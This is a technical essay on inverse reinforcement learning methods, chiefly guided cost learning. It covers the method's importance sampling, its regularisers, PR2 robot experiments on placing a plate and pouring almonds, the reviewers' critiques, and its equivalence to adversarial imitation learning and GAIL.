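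Boularias and colleagues compared their method, relative entropy IRL, with a version of maximum-entropy IRL that first estimates the transition probabilities from sampled trajectories. Both learned well from 10 demonstrations on a small simulated racetrack, partly because every race began on the same line and the transitions were easy to estimate. On a 50 by 50 grid with random starting points, the transition estimates were poor, and the maximum-entropy version never learned that the goal was valuable. Relative entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the true one from 10 demonstrations and 10 sampled trajectories.

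They also tested it on ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. They used 10 of 17 recorded human movements as demonstrations. They altered the other seven slightly so that the ball missed, and used them as starting points for training new policies on the learned reward. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the success rate reached 100 per cent. One of the 290 features switched on when the ball was in the cup, so the result shows that a reward can be learned without a model of the dynamics when the features already describe the goal.

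Path integral IRL samples motions near the demonstrations. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) assumes only that each demonstration is better than similar motions, rather than better than all possible motions. This weaker assumption suits a method that compares each demonstration with small variations of it. The method uses an l1 penalty to select features, and with a linear cost the fitting problem is convex, so any local minimum is global. But comparing a motion only with its neighbours gives little information about the cost farther away.

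*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2011) had already described a related method that, after each cost update, computed the best trajectory for the new cost and added it to the samples. In a simulation of a point mass with one demonstration, 50 variations of it and six known features, the excess cost fell over the rounds, though Aghasadeghi and Bretl called the results preliminary. The method required known dynamics and, like path integral IRL, did not divide by the sampling density.

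Relative entropy and path integral IRL keep the sampling distribution fixed, which works badly when good motions are rare. Random torques, for example, will almost never push a peg into a hole. In the earlier example, suppose the sampler occasionally produces a third trajectory with a cost of 1 and a density of 0.001. Its weight is 368, which is 99.7 per cent of the total, so the gradient depends almost entirely on that one motion. Usually the sampler misses such a trajectory, and the estimate of Z is then too low. Drawing more samples from the same distribution improves the estimate only slowly.

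### Training the policy and the cost in turn

The best sampling distribution makes q(τ) proportional to exp(−c(τ)). Every ratio exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) then equals Z, so a single sample would give Z exactly. But this distribution is the maximum-entropy model's prediction of how an expert would behave under the current cost. Sampling from it would require solving the control problem that sampling was meant to avoid, and solving it again after every change to the cost.

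Finn, Levine and Abbeel approached this distribution gradually. The usual measure of how far q is from the model p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two are equal. Substituting the formula for p gives

KL(q‖p) = E[c(τ)] + E[log q(τ)] + log Z

with both averages taken over q. The last term doesn't depend on q, and E[log q(τ)] is the entropy of q with its sign reversed. Bringing the sampler closer to the model therefore means training a policy to have low cost and high entropy, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a bonus for randomness.

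The policy does not have to be optimal, because the importance weights correct for the remaining difference. Gleave and Toyer point out that a few steps of reinforcement learning after each cost update can be enough. Earlier IRL methods such as Deep Maximum Entropy IRL solve a complete planning problem for each change to the reward, while guided cost learning updates the cost many times between small improvements to the policy.

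The alternation also helps with a problem that Wulfmeier found in the driving data, where the network received no correction for places that neither the drivers nor the planner visited. If the network mistakenly gives a low cost to a motion that nobody has demonstrated, the policy will tend to move towards it. The motion then appears among the samples, and the next update raises its cost. This corrects only mistakes that the policy can reach, so the cost can still be wrong elsewhere.

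Each iteration of the main algorithm has four steps:

1. The robot runs several trials with the current controller.
2. The algorithm adds them to the pool of all trials so far.
3. It updates the cost on the pool and the demonstrations.
4. It uses the latest trials to improve the controller for the new cost.

The first controller can be random, or it can follow the average demonstration and vary as much as the demonstrations did. Guided cost learning produces both a cost function and a controller.

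For step 4, Finn, Levine and Abbeel adapted a method from *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics* (Levine and Abbeel, 2014). The controller sets the robot's torques as a linear function of its state, plus Gaussian noise, with separate coefficients for each time step. An arm's dynamics are nonlinear, but a linear approximation is often good enough over a small range of motion, so the method fits one for each time step by regression on the latest trials. The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard procedure that works backwards from the end of the motion, then computes a better controller.

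In the simulated experiments, each iteration had only five trials. For a task with 26 state variables and 7 torques, the regression for one state variable at one time step has 34 coefficients, so five data points are far too few. The method therefore fits a rough model of the dynamics to all the trials so far and uses it as a prior for the regressions. This greatly reduces the number of trials needed, because the robot's motion is similar at neighbouring time steps and in successive iterations.

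The linear models are reliable only near the motions they were fitted to. Without a constraint, the regulator could produce a controller that moves the arm far from those motions, where the models would not match the real dynamics. The algorithm therefore keeps the KL divergence between the new controller and the previous one below a limit. This also keeps the policy from adapting too closely to an early cost that may be badly wrong. The limit grows or shrinks according to how well the models predicted the last improvement. Because the cost changes between iterations, the algorithm measures both the predicted and the actual improvement with the previous cost. Otherwise, a change in the cost could be mistaken for an error in the model of the arm.

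### One update of the cost

The second algorithm carries out the third step, training the network. At each iteration, it takes a random batch of demonstrations and a random batch of samples from the pool, adds the demonstrations to the samples, estimates the gradient and updates the weights.

The pool contains trials from every controller so far, because discarding the old ones would waste the robot time spent collecting them. Each trial's weight is divided by a density. Finn, Levine and Abbeel used the average density under all the controllers, as if one mixture of them had produced the whole pool. Suppose a trajectory has a density of 0.01 under the first controller, which produced it, and 0.5 under the second. Dividing by 0.01 would multiply its weight by 100, while dividing by the average of 0.255 multiplies it by only 3.9.

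Adding the demonstrations to the samples prevents a failure that Finn, Levine and Abbeel often saw with small batches. If a batch contains no demonstrations, the network can raise the cost of every sample without limit while keeping the cost of the demonstrations low. The logarithm in the loss then falls towards minus infinity, so the loss has no minimum and training does not converge. This cannot happen with the true Z, because the integral covers all trajectories, including the demonstrated ones. When the demonstrations are in the batch, their terms keep the estimate of Z from approaching zero.

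Finn, Christiano and colleagues give a second reason for including the demonstrations, which is that the estimate has high variance if the sampler misses low-cost trajectories. Training gives the demonstrations a low cost, so including them covers the most important region even while the policy is poor. The density of the demonstrations is unknown because nobody has a formula for how a person moves. Finn, Levine and Abbeel approximated it by fitting a single Gaussian to the demonstrated trajectories.

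The table compares the four sampling methods.

| | Cost or reward | Source of samples | Divides by the sampling density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boularias and colleagues | Weighted sum of features | A fixed policy | Yes |
| Kalakrishnan and colleagues | Weighted sum of features | Variations of the demonstrations | No |
| Aghasadeghi and Bretl | Weighted sum of features | Variations of one demonstration, plus the best trajectory for each new cost | No |
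| *Guided Cost Learning* | Neural network | A policy that improves after every cost update, plus the demonstrations | Yes |

### What the network and the regularisers assume

A flexible cost can fit demonstrations without describing their goal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) analyses a variant of guided cost learning that includes the transition probabilities and lets the reward change over time. This variant generally returns a reward under which every state has the same value. In the causal model, such a reward equals the logarithm of the policy's action probabilities plus a constant. It gives an action a high score because the expert often took it, and contains no separate description of a goal.

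Finn, Levine and Abbeel steered their network towards a goal through its structure. The cost of a state x and torques u is

c(x, u) = ‖A·y + b‖² + w·‖u‖²

where y is a list of features that the network computes from the state. In the simulated tasks it used two hidden layers and 20 or 100 features. Training adjusts the network's weights as well as A and b. The first term is never negative, and is lowest where A·y + b is zero, so the formula describes a target and penalises distance from it in the space of learned features. The second term penalises effort. The researchers fixed its weight w by hand, so the demonstrations could not affect how much effort matters in itself.

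The network starts as the identity function, so its features are initially a copy of the state. Units that replace negative numbers with zero can represent this function in pairs, because z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z). The cost therefore starts as a quadratic function of positions and speeds, and becomes more complicated only as training changes it. This biases training towards simple costs, and Finn, Levine and Abbeel found that it improved generalisation.

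"Guided Cost Learning" also added two regularisers, because the usual penalties on large weights were too weak. In a deep network, two weights of the same size can have very different effects on the cost. The new penalties apply instead to how the cost changes along a trajectory.

The first is

g_lcr = Σ [ (c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁)) ]²

The locally constant rate (lcr) regulariser is zero when the cost changes by the same amount at every step, and it applies to both demonstrations and samples. Costs of 10, 8, 6 and 4 have no penalty, but costs of 10, 10, 10 and 4 have a penalty of 36 because the whole fall comes in one step. The regulariser reflects an assumption that progress is gradual, so it favours a cost that gives the robot some guidance all the way to the goal. A policy optimiser can follow such a cost much more easily than one that stays flat until success. Finn, Levine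 and Abbeel acknowledged that some tasks call for sharp changes, but found slowly changing costs adequate for theirs.

The second regulariser applies only to demonstrations:

g_mono = Σ [ max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1) ]²

"Guided Cost Learning" describes this penalty as encouraging the cost to fall at every step. But the printed formula penalises only rises of more than 1, so a rise of 3 has a penalty of 4 and a rise of 0.5 has none. A plus sign before the last 1 would penalise every step on which the cost failed to fall by at least 1, which is closer to the description. Both versions assume that the expert makes steady progress towards a final state. This is reasonable for inserting a peg but wrong for stirring a pot, where the hand keeps returning to the same positions. It is also doubtful for a demonstrator who makes a mistake and has to back up.

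These choices are a prior about the task, like the penalties in the three-path example. The formula assumes that there is a target, and the regularisers assume that the expert approaches it steadily, although no feature specifies where the peg should go. Gleave and Toyer describe the architecture and the regularisers as particularly well suited to the goal-reaching tasks on which Finn, Levine and Abbeel tested them. The method requires much less knowledge of each task than the table-tennis features did, but the designer must still know what kind of task it is.

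### Recovering a known distribution

Finn, Levine and Abbeel first checked the algorithm on a point mass, a simulated object with a position and a speed but no size. They drew 40 demonstrations from four known distributions of trajectories to the origin, one for each starting point. Because they knew the true distributions, they could measure how far the learned controllers deviated from them.

| Version | Result |
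|---|---|
| True densities for the demonstrations | KL divergence of 230.66 over 100 time steps |
| Densities estimated with one Gaussian | KL divergence of 272.71 |
| No importance weights | Similar mean, variance much too large |
| No entropy term in the policy objective | Similar mean, variance of zero |

Estimating the demonstrations' densities made the result only slightly worse, which supports the single-Gaussian approximation, at least where the true trajectories are also Gaussian. Finn, Levine and Abbeel considered both results close to the true distribution, although perfect recovery would give a divergence of zero.

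The method fails without an entropy term because minimising cost alone does not reward the policy for varying its motions. It fails without importance weights because the policy already produces low-cost trajectories more often, so also weighting them by exp(−c) counts the same preference twice. In the simplest case, where every sample comes from the current policy and that policy is optimal, the samples count in proportion to exp(−2c). Training matches this distribution to the demonstrations, which makes c half as large as it should be. A policy trained on the halved cost varies too much, and for Gaussian trajectories its variance is double the correct value.

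The point-mass experiment is therefore evidence that both components help recover how strongly the expert prefers one motion to another. It is weaker evidence that a robot needs them to complete a task, because all the versions found roughly the right average motion, which is enough for many tasks.

### Navigation, reaching and peg insertion

The three main simulated tasks were harder. For each, the researchers defined a true cost, trained a policy on it, and recorded demonstrations from that policy. Each run lasted five seconds, or 100 time steps.

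| Task | State variables | Demonstrations | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point around obstacles | 4 | 40 from 32 starting positions | A complicated cost |
| Reaching with a three-link arm | 10 | 20 from 12 starting positions | Obstacles |
| Inserting a peg with a seven-joint arm | 26 | 20 from 16 hole positions | Contact with the table |

The number for the first task comes from the paper's appendix; the main text gives a range of 20 to 32 demonstrations for all the tasks.

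The peg had to go into a hole 10 centimetres deep, which the researchers moved within a square 10 centimetres wide. Finn, Levine and Abbeel found that this precision required a fairly complicated true cost, w·d² + v·log(d² + α), where d is the distance between the peg and its target position. The logarithm falls steeply close to the target, so the last small part of the insertion still matters.

The network for peg insertion had about 16,000 adjustable parameters, but 20 demonstrations of 100 steps contain only 2,000 recorded states, too few on their own to determine that many parameters. The comparison samples, the form of the cost and the regularisers must have made the fit usable.

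Finn, Levine and Abbeel compared their method with relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, the only earlier methods they knew of that could work with unknown dynamics. They extended both to nonlinear costs and took the fixed samples for them from either a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations. They ran each method four times on each of four test conditions.

*Guided Cost Learning* reports that the new method could generally learn more complex tasks than the earlier ones. Giving the earlier methods more samples generally did not help, because the extra samples came from the same distribution. This is good evidence for adapting the sampler. If anything, the comparison of sample counts favored the earlier methods, because it left out the further trials they needed to train a policy on the finished cost.

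The demonstrations were easier to learn from than human ones would be, because the researchers generated them with the same kind of policy optimiser that guided cost learning uses. The expert's motions were therefore of a kind that the learner's controller could produce, and they came from an actual cost. Neither condition is guaranteed when a person guides a robot arm by hand.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel tested the regularisers by removing each one in turn on the reaching and peg tasks. The steady-rate regulariser, which encodes the assumption that cost changes gradually, improved the results significantly in all four settings they tried. With so few demonstrations, the arm failed to insert the peg, the hardest task, without it. The falling-cost regulariser helped in three of the four settings.

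### The reviewers' objections

The three reviewers for ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, agreed that the problem was worth solving but disagreed about how much of the work was new. They reviewed the submitted draft, so some of their complaints concern details that the published version changed or filled in.

One reviewer objected to the word "deep" in the title, since the networks had at most two hidden layers and few parameters by the standards of the time. The simulated experiments left it uncertain whether the sampled gradient would work for larger networks. Even the small network failed without regularisation, which suggests that a larger one would have needed stronger assumptions or more data.

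A second reviewer wrote that researchers had studied each component before and that it was unclear which ones were necessary. The reviewer suggested that the older methods might do just as well with a neural network in place of their linear cost. Finn, Levine and Abbeel made that replacement in the published comparison, and the older methods still did worse. The ablations also suggest that the steady-rate regulariser helps in completing the tasks, and that the importance weights and the entropy term help in recovering the variance. There is less evidence for the identity initialisation and for including demonstrations in each batch, which the researchers reported were helpful without giving figures to show by how much.

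The third reviewer considered the paper the first to unify these ideas and found the experiments convincing, but asked whether alternating between updating the cost and the policy could get stuck in a local optimum. Averaging over four runs doesn't rule this out. The reviewer also noticed that starting from the demonstrations seemed to give steadier results but a higher final cost than starting at random. A plausible reason is that a controller that starts near the demonstrations explores less, so the network is trained on fewer examples of failure.

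*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on guided cost learning and its sampled estimate of Z. *rePIRL* (2026) applies the same scheme to language models, using expert examples to learn rewards for reasoning. It samples from a policy that is not yet optimal, corrects the bias with importance weights, and trains the policy with an entropy bonus.

The second reviewer also asked why a cost and a policy should be learned together, and what justified keeping the policy when the cost failed. In the simulated tests, the researchers trained and scored the policy on the same conditions, and the cost was still changing during training. The policy's success therefore doesn't show that the finished cost could train a new policy from scratch. On the PR2 robot, Finn, Levine and Abbeel tested the policy and the finished cost separately, and the results were very different for one of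 the two tasks.

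## Placing a dish and pouring almonds: the evidence from the PR2 robot

The PR2 is a wheeled research robot with two arms. Finn, Levine and Abbeel used one of its seven-jointed arms to place a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. They chose tasks with delicate objects, for which a cost function is hard to write by hand. The one they wrote for the plate task produced a fast, rough motion that cracked a plate during training.

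The controller set the torque at each joint 20 times a second, and each trial lasted five seconds, or 100 time steps. People gave the demonstrations by kinesthetic teaching, which means moving the robot's arm through the task by hand while the robot records the motion. Guided cost learning then started from a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration.

### The plate

The robot's state consisted of 32 numbers: the seven joint angles, the positions of three points on the gripper, and the velocities of all of these. Three points are enough to determine the gripper's position and orientation. The cost network received only the 18 numbers for the three points' positions and velocities. The positions were measured relative to where the points should be when the plate is in its slot. Neither the state nor the cost used camera images.

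People demonstrated the task at nine positions along a rack 43 centimetres long. The robot then learned the cost and a controller at a tenth position between the others. A run succeeded if the plate ended up in the correct slot, unbroken. The main text gives between 25 and 30 demonstrations for both robot tasks, but the more detailed appendix gives 20 for the plate and 30 for pouring.

The inputs already specified where the plate belonged, so the robot did not have to work it out. Finn's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also list the plate's goal pose as part of the state for this task. The learned features y in the cost's main term, ‖A·y + b‖², start as a copy of the inputs. If b is zero, that term is therefore lowest when the gripper is at rest at the target, even before any training. The robot had to learn the rest from the demonstrations, such as the direction of approach,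 the speed, and which errors matter most.

### The almonds

To pour, the robot had to keep its own cup upright until it reached the target cup, then tip its own cup. In each of the 30 demonstrations, the target cup stood at a different place within a 28 by 13 centimetre rectangle. The robot had no direct measurement of the target cup's position and had to find it with a camera.

For this, Finn, Levine and Abbeel used a method from *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning* (Finn, Tan and colleagues, 2015). An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. This one reduces a camera image to a short list of points, each marking where one of its filters responds most strongly, and then reconstructs a small grey version of the image from the points alone. The points contain only positions, so the reconstruction is good only if they follow the objects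 that move, and nobody has to label those objects. Training also penalises sudden changes in a point's velocity, using the same kind of formula that guided cost learning applies to changes in the cost.

The autoencoder for pouring learned from 3,000 images, 100 from each demonstration. In the 2015 design, its first layer starts with filters from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The pouring task therefore also relied on some data from outside its demonstrations. Two points remained after pruning, and together with their velocities they brought the robot's state to 40 numbers. The cost network received 26 of these, all except the joint angles and their velocities.

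The features were learned from data, but the procedure for learning them needed careful design. Finn and colleagues had tested the procedure by having the same kind of arm push a toy block 30 centimetres across a table. The block ended up an average of 0.9 centimetres from its target. Without the penalty on changes in velocity, the error was 5.1 centimetres, slightly worse than the 4.6 centimetres of a controller without vision. Without pruning, the controller became unstable.

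The researchers scored the pouring by putting 15 almonds in the robot's cup and measuring the percentage that ended up in the target cup, not the percentage of successful runs. A score of 80 per cent could mean that the robot spilled three almonds every time, or that it poured perfectly in four runs out of five and spilled all 15 in the fifth.

### The results

The researchers compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL, which fits a cost to a fixed set of samples. Both methods used the same kind of neural network and the same regularisers. For pouring, the researchers also tried an affine cost, which uses the inputs directly as features.

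| Task and cost | Method | Controller trained along with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost | Trials for learning the cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | Relative entropy IRL | Not applicable | 0% | 100 | 8 min 20 s |
| Plate, neural network | Guided cost learning | 100% | 100% | 90 | 7 min 30 s |
| Pouring, affine | Relative entropy IRL | Not applicable | 0% | 150 | 12 min 30 s |
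| Pouring, affine | Guided cost learning | 0% | No result given | 120 | 10 min |
| Pouring, neural network | Relative entropy IRL | Not applicable | 10% | 150 at each of two cup positions | 12 min 30 s each |
| Pouring, neural network | Guided cost learning | 84.7% | 34% | 75 and 130 at two cup positions | 6 min 15 s and 10 min 50 s |

Each running time is the number of trials multiplied by five seconds. The pouring scores with a neural network are averages over the two cup positions.

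One of the ICML reviewers asked why relative entropy IRL had no score for a controller. It does not train one while it learns the cost, so the researchers had to test it by training a policy on the finished cost. The fair comparison is with a new policy trained on guided cost learning's finished cost. For the plate, guided cost learning's cost scored 100 per cent on this test and the relative entropy cost scored 0. For pouring, the scores were 34 and 10 per cent, a much smaller gap than if the relative entropy cost is compared with guided cost learning's own controller, which scored 84.7 per cent. That controller landed 12.7 of the 15 almonds on average, while the new policy trained on guided cost learning's cost landed 5.1 and the one trained on the relative entropy cost landed 1.5.

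Each score is an average over ten runs, so it is very uncertain. If the runs are independent, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70 per cent. Repeated runs of one controller also don't show how much the results would change if the robot learned the task again. In the simulated experiments, the researchers averaged over four training runs.

The affine cost failed completely at pouring, probably because the correct tilt for the cup depends on its position in a nonlinear way. In a simplified case where the only inputs are the cup's distance from the target and its tilt, the tilt with the lowest affine cost must change linearly with distance. If the cost is lowest for an upright cup at 20 centimetres and a tilt of 120 degrees at the target, it is also lowest for a tilt of 60 degrees at 10 centimetres, and the robot starts spilling almonds on the table.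 A network with a hidden layer can keep the lowest-cost tilt at zero until the cup is close. This comparison is the only direct evidence from the robot that the neural network was necessary, since the researchers did not try an affine cost for placing the plate.

### What the trial counts leave out

The counts cover only the trials used to learn the cost function. They leave out the trials needed to train a new policy on a finished cost function, so the total robot time needed to reach 34 per cent for pouring, or the second 100 per cent for the plate, is unknown. They also leave out the demonstrations, which add about 100 seconds of motion for the plate and 150 seconds for pouring.

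Running time is also shorter than the time the experiment takes, because between trials someone has to put the plate back or refill the cup, and the computer has to update the cost and the controller. Later researchers have sometimes counted this time too. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026), robots learned to pick up and place an object in 40 minutes or less, including resets and computation.

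The runs of 75 and 130 pouring trials each produced a controller for a single cup position. If the cup moves, the robot needs another round of trials, unless the learned cost function can be used to train a good policy for the new position. The effort of using the method in a kitchen would depend mostly on how often the robot needs new trials.

Even so, learning the cost along with the controller does not seem to have taken many more trials than learning the controller alone. Finn and colleagues had needed 50 to 75 trials to train their final controllers on a cost they specified themselves with a target gripper position and a picture of the finished task. They used a similar reinforcement-learning method, also with five-second trials, and their robot dropped a bag into a bowl in all ten runs and scooped up a bag of rice in nine out of ten. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different,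 and the count of 50 to 75 excludes about 50 earlier trials that supplied images for the autoencoder.

### A good policy and a poor cost

For pouring, the controller scored 84.7 per cent, while new policies trained on the finished cost scored only 34 per cent. Finn, Levine and Abbeel attribute the gap to the demonstrations, which cover only some of the ways the task can vary. When the robot practises with the cup in a new position, its failures give the network examples of what to avoid, and the cost becomes accurate around the motions the robot is trying, though not necessarily elsewhere. Training a new policy later does not correct the finished cost in this way.

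However, the new policies started from scratch and also had to pour into a cup in a new position, so either change could explain the low score. Training a new policy at the original cup position would have separated the two effects.

The coordinates given to the network may also explain why the plate's cost transferred and the almonds' cost did not. In the plate task, all positions were relative to the target slot, so a gripper five centimetres above a new slot produces the same inputs as one five centimetres above the old slot. In the pouring task, the network received the gripper's position in space and the visual points' positions in the camera image. It had to learn from the data how the two relate, and a new cup position produced combinations of inputs it had not seen. The 100 per cent success rate with the plate is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears, especially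 since the new position lay between the demonstrated ones.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel suggested training on a series of new cup positions until the network had enough data to learn a cost that works everywhere. In the meantime, they recommended keeping the policy and discarding the cost. This is sensible if the goal is to pour the almonds. Used this way, the method learns a policy from demonstrations by assuming that the demonstrator was minimising some unknown cost, and they describe it in similar terms.

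In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) object to calling this kind of result reward learning. They argue that if the reward can't train a new policy, the method has learned a policy and used the reward only as a training aid. They studied rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of short trajectories rather than from demonstrations, and froze each reward to train new policies on it. In one test with a simulated running robot, giving the original policy more practice between rounds of comparisons improved that policy, but new policies trained on the frozen reward performed worse.

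McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled policy supplies mostly good behaviour, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy behaviour every new policy starts with. Guided cost learning has a similar tendency because it moves its samples towards low-cost motions, although it also keeps the earlier trials. But the evidence from McKinney and colleagues does not apply directly to the robot, and in a small grid world they found no clear effect of extra practice. New policies trained there on the average of five reward networks did at least as well as the originals, while many trained on a single network did much worse. Finn, Levine and Abbeel did not test such an average on the robot.

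Later summaries of the experiments can hide the gap. The short account in the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) presents the robot tasks as evidence that the method can learn manipulation, but omits the scores for new policies. It also describes the robot as pouring water rather than almonds.

### The attempt to learn from pixels

Finn, Levine and Abbeel also tried to compute the cost directly from the camera's pixels. They reported in a footnote that this failed because the problem was too underdetermined. Many costs fitted the images from 30 demonstrations, and none of the regularisers favoured a cost based on the cups.

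Guiding the robot's arm by hand to give demonstrations makes the problem worse, because the person's hands and arms can appear in the images but are absent when the robot moves by itself. Each update lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the robot's own trials, so a network can reduce the loss by using any visible difference between them. It could fit the data well by giving a low cost to any image with a human arm in it, but that cost would be useless for training because the robot cannot make a person appear. Finn, Levine and Abbeel noted that images of human demonstrations differ greatly from images of the robot's trials, and suggested borrowing methods from computer vision that force a network to treat the two alike.

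Reducing each image to two points makes this kind of mistake much less likely, and later work often does the same. In *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020) learned costs from four points that a pretrained detector found in each image. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used pretrained vision models to track points in coordinates centred on the objects. Here too, the choice of representation partly replaces hand-chosen features.

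### How strong is the claim of sample efficiency?

The abstract of *Guided Cost Learning* claims a substantial improvement over earlier methods in both task complexity and sample efficiency. The robot results support the complexity claim better than the efficiency claim. Comparing efficiency requires counting the trials each method needs to reach the same level of performance, and the results don't allow this because relative entropy IRL never reached a useful level on either task. The trial counts for the plate, 90 and 100, are nearly the same.

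The method of Boularias and colleagues is the only earlier one tested on the robot. Finn, Levine and Abbeel chose it because it had done better than path integral IRL in their simulations. But Boularias and colleagues had used 1,000 sampled trajectories in their ball-in-a-cup experiment, with features that already described success, so 100 or 150 samples and a neural network may have been a hard test for their method. More samples might not have helped, since they generally made little difference in the simulated comparisons.

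The structure built into the cost also reduced what the robot had to learn. The inputs for the plate task specified the target, and for both tasks the formula and the regularisers assumed steady progress towards a target. This structure cannot explain the whole result, because relative entropy IRL also had it and failed. The difference between the two methods must come largely from adapting the samples and the controller during training. But the researchers did not remove the regularisers or the target-relative inputs in the robot experiments, so it is unclear how many trials guided cost learning would have needed without them.

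A more serious omission is a comparison with behaviour cloning, which would have shown whether learning a cost was worthwhile. Cloning from these demonstrations would have been awkward, because a person who moves the arm supplies much of the force, so the robot's recorded torques are not the ones it would need to repeat the motion. But the robot began with a controller that followed the average demonstration. Finn, Levine and Abbeel did not report that controller's score, which would have been a simpler way to show how much the later training improved on plain imitation.

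The nearest evidence comes from later PR2 experiments that also involved Abbeel. In *Deep Imitation Learning for Complex Manipulation Tasks from Virtual Reality Teleoperation*, Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) operated the robot remotely with a headset and hand controllers, which kept human arms out of the images and recorded commands that a policy could copy. They used behaviour cloning to train a separate policy for each of ten tasks from colour and depth images. With 60 to 319 demonstrations per task, success rates ranged from 80 to 98.9 per cent. The policy for placing a toy fruit on a plate was trained on 109 demonstrations and succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

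These demonstrations took between 10 and 25 minutes per task, compared with two and a half minutes for the almonds. But Zhang and colleagues' method learned without robot trials, and each policy handled a range of starting situations, while guided cost learning needed 6 to 11 minutes of trials for each cup position. The tasks and scoring differ too much to say which method is better, but the comparison suggests that guided cost learning needed fewer demonstrations mainly because it used more robot trials. That is a good trade when a person's time is scarce and the robot can practise safely.

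## Adversarial methods and the test of moving a reward to a new setting

On the PR2 robot, guided cost learning produced a policy that poured almonds well, but new policies trained on the learned cost function performed badly. Adversarial methods, developed from 2016 onwards, also alternate between improving a policy and updating a learned reward. Some keep only the policy, while others are designed to learn a reward that is useful in a new setting.

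Adversarial methods are based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator network estimates the probability that a given sample is real. In imitation learning, the policy replaces the generator and the demonstrations replace the real images. The discriminator's output D is its estimate of the probability that a piece of behaviour came from a demonstration rather than from the agent, and the agent earns more reward where D is higher.

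With equal numbers of examples from both sources, the best possible discriminator is

D = p / (p + q)

where p is the probability of the behaviour under the demonstrator and q its probability under the agent's policy. Suppose that at a certain junction the demonstrator brakes 60 per cent of the time and the agent 20 per cent. For braking, D is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and for not braking it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33. If the reward is log D − log(1 − D), braking pays 1.10 and not braking pays −0.69, so the agent learns to brake more often. The two rewards shrink as it does so, and both reach zero when the agent also brakes 60 per cent of the time. This reward measures how the agent's behaviour differs from the demonstrator's, not how good the behaviour is.

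### The equivalence with guided cost learning

In 2016, Finn and colleagues showed that one kind of GAN is mathematically the same as guided cost learning. An ordinary discriminator has to estimate D from examples alone. But when the generator is a policy, the algorithm can calculate the density q(τ) with which it produces a trajectory τ, so only the demonstrator's density is unknown. Finn and colleagues used the maximum-entropy model exp(−c(τ))/Z for that density. Writing it as exp(f(τ)), with f(τ) = −c(τ) − log Z, gives

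D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + q(τ))

The discriminator's loss is the usual one for a classifier with two classes:

L = −E_p[log D(τ)] − E_q[log(1 − D(τ))]

Here E_p is an average over demonstrations and E_q an average over the agent's trajectories. The derivative of log D is (1 − D)·∂f/∂θ, and the derivative of log(1 − D) is −D·∂f/∂θ. Collecting the terms gives the direction in which training moves the weights:

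−∂L/∂θ = E_p[∂f/∂θ] − E_μ[w(τ) · ∂f/∂θ]

w(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (½·exp(f(τ)) + ½·q(τ))

where E_μ is an average over a pool that is half demonstrations and half agent trajectories. This is a demonstrated term minus an expected one, as in every maximum-entropy method so far. The weight w is the model's density divided by an estimate of the pool's density, which is the importance weight of guided cost learning when the demonstrations are in the pool. Training also adjusts log Z as a separate parameter. Setting its derivative to zero gives E_μ[w] = 1, and solving this for Z gives the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function.

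The policy's side of the contest matches too. Substituting the formula for D gives

log D(τ) − log(1 − D(τ)) = f(τ) − log q(τ)

Averaged over the policy's trajectories, this is the policy's entropy minus the expected cost, minus the constant log Z. Guided cost learning trains its sampler to maximise the same quantity, apart from the constant.

The GAN version differs in one detail from the robot experiments, which estimated the density of the demonstrations with a fitted Gaussian rather than the current model. The result is only a derivation, with no experiments on how well the GAN version trains.

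The comparison helps explain why IRL can succeed where behaviour cloning fails. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the policy can represent only a single Gaussian. Maximum-likelihood cloning has to cover both groups, so it centres the Gaussian on the obstacle. Adversarial training penalises the policy for motions that are unlikely under the model, so the policy tends to pass the obstacle on one side. This loses some of the variety in the demonstrations but avoids the collision.

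### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a method should learn a cost at all if its user only wants a policy. They proved that running IRL and then training a policy on the result is equivalent to solving a single problem:

minimise over π: −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

H is the causal entropy of the policy. The occupancy measure ρ is how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. ψ* measures the mismatch between ρ and ρ_E, and its form depends on the regulariser ψ that IRL applies to the cost.

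With no regulariser, the policy must match the expert's occupancy exactly. This is a bad aim when demonstrations are few, because the policy would have to avoid every state and action that they don't include, which is most of them. Ho and Ermon chose a regulariser for which ψ* is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two distributions. This divergence is also, up to a constant, the negative of the best possible discriminator's loss. Training a discriminator therefore estimates how far the policy is from the expert.

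Their method, GAIL, repeatedly runs the policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and improves the policy with the reward −log(1 − D). The policy updates use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. The discriminator scores individual state-action pairs rather than whole trajectories.

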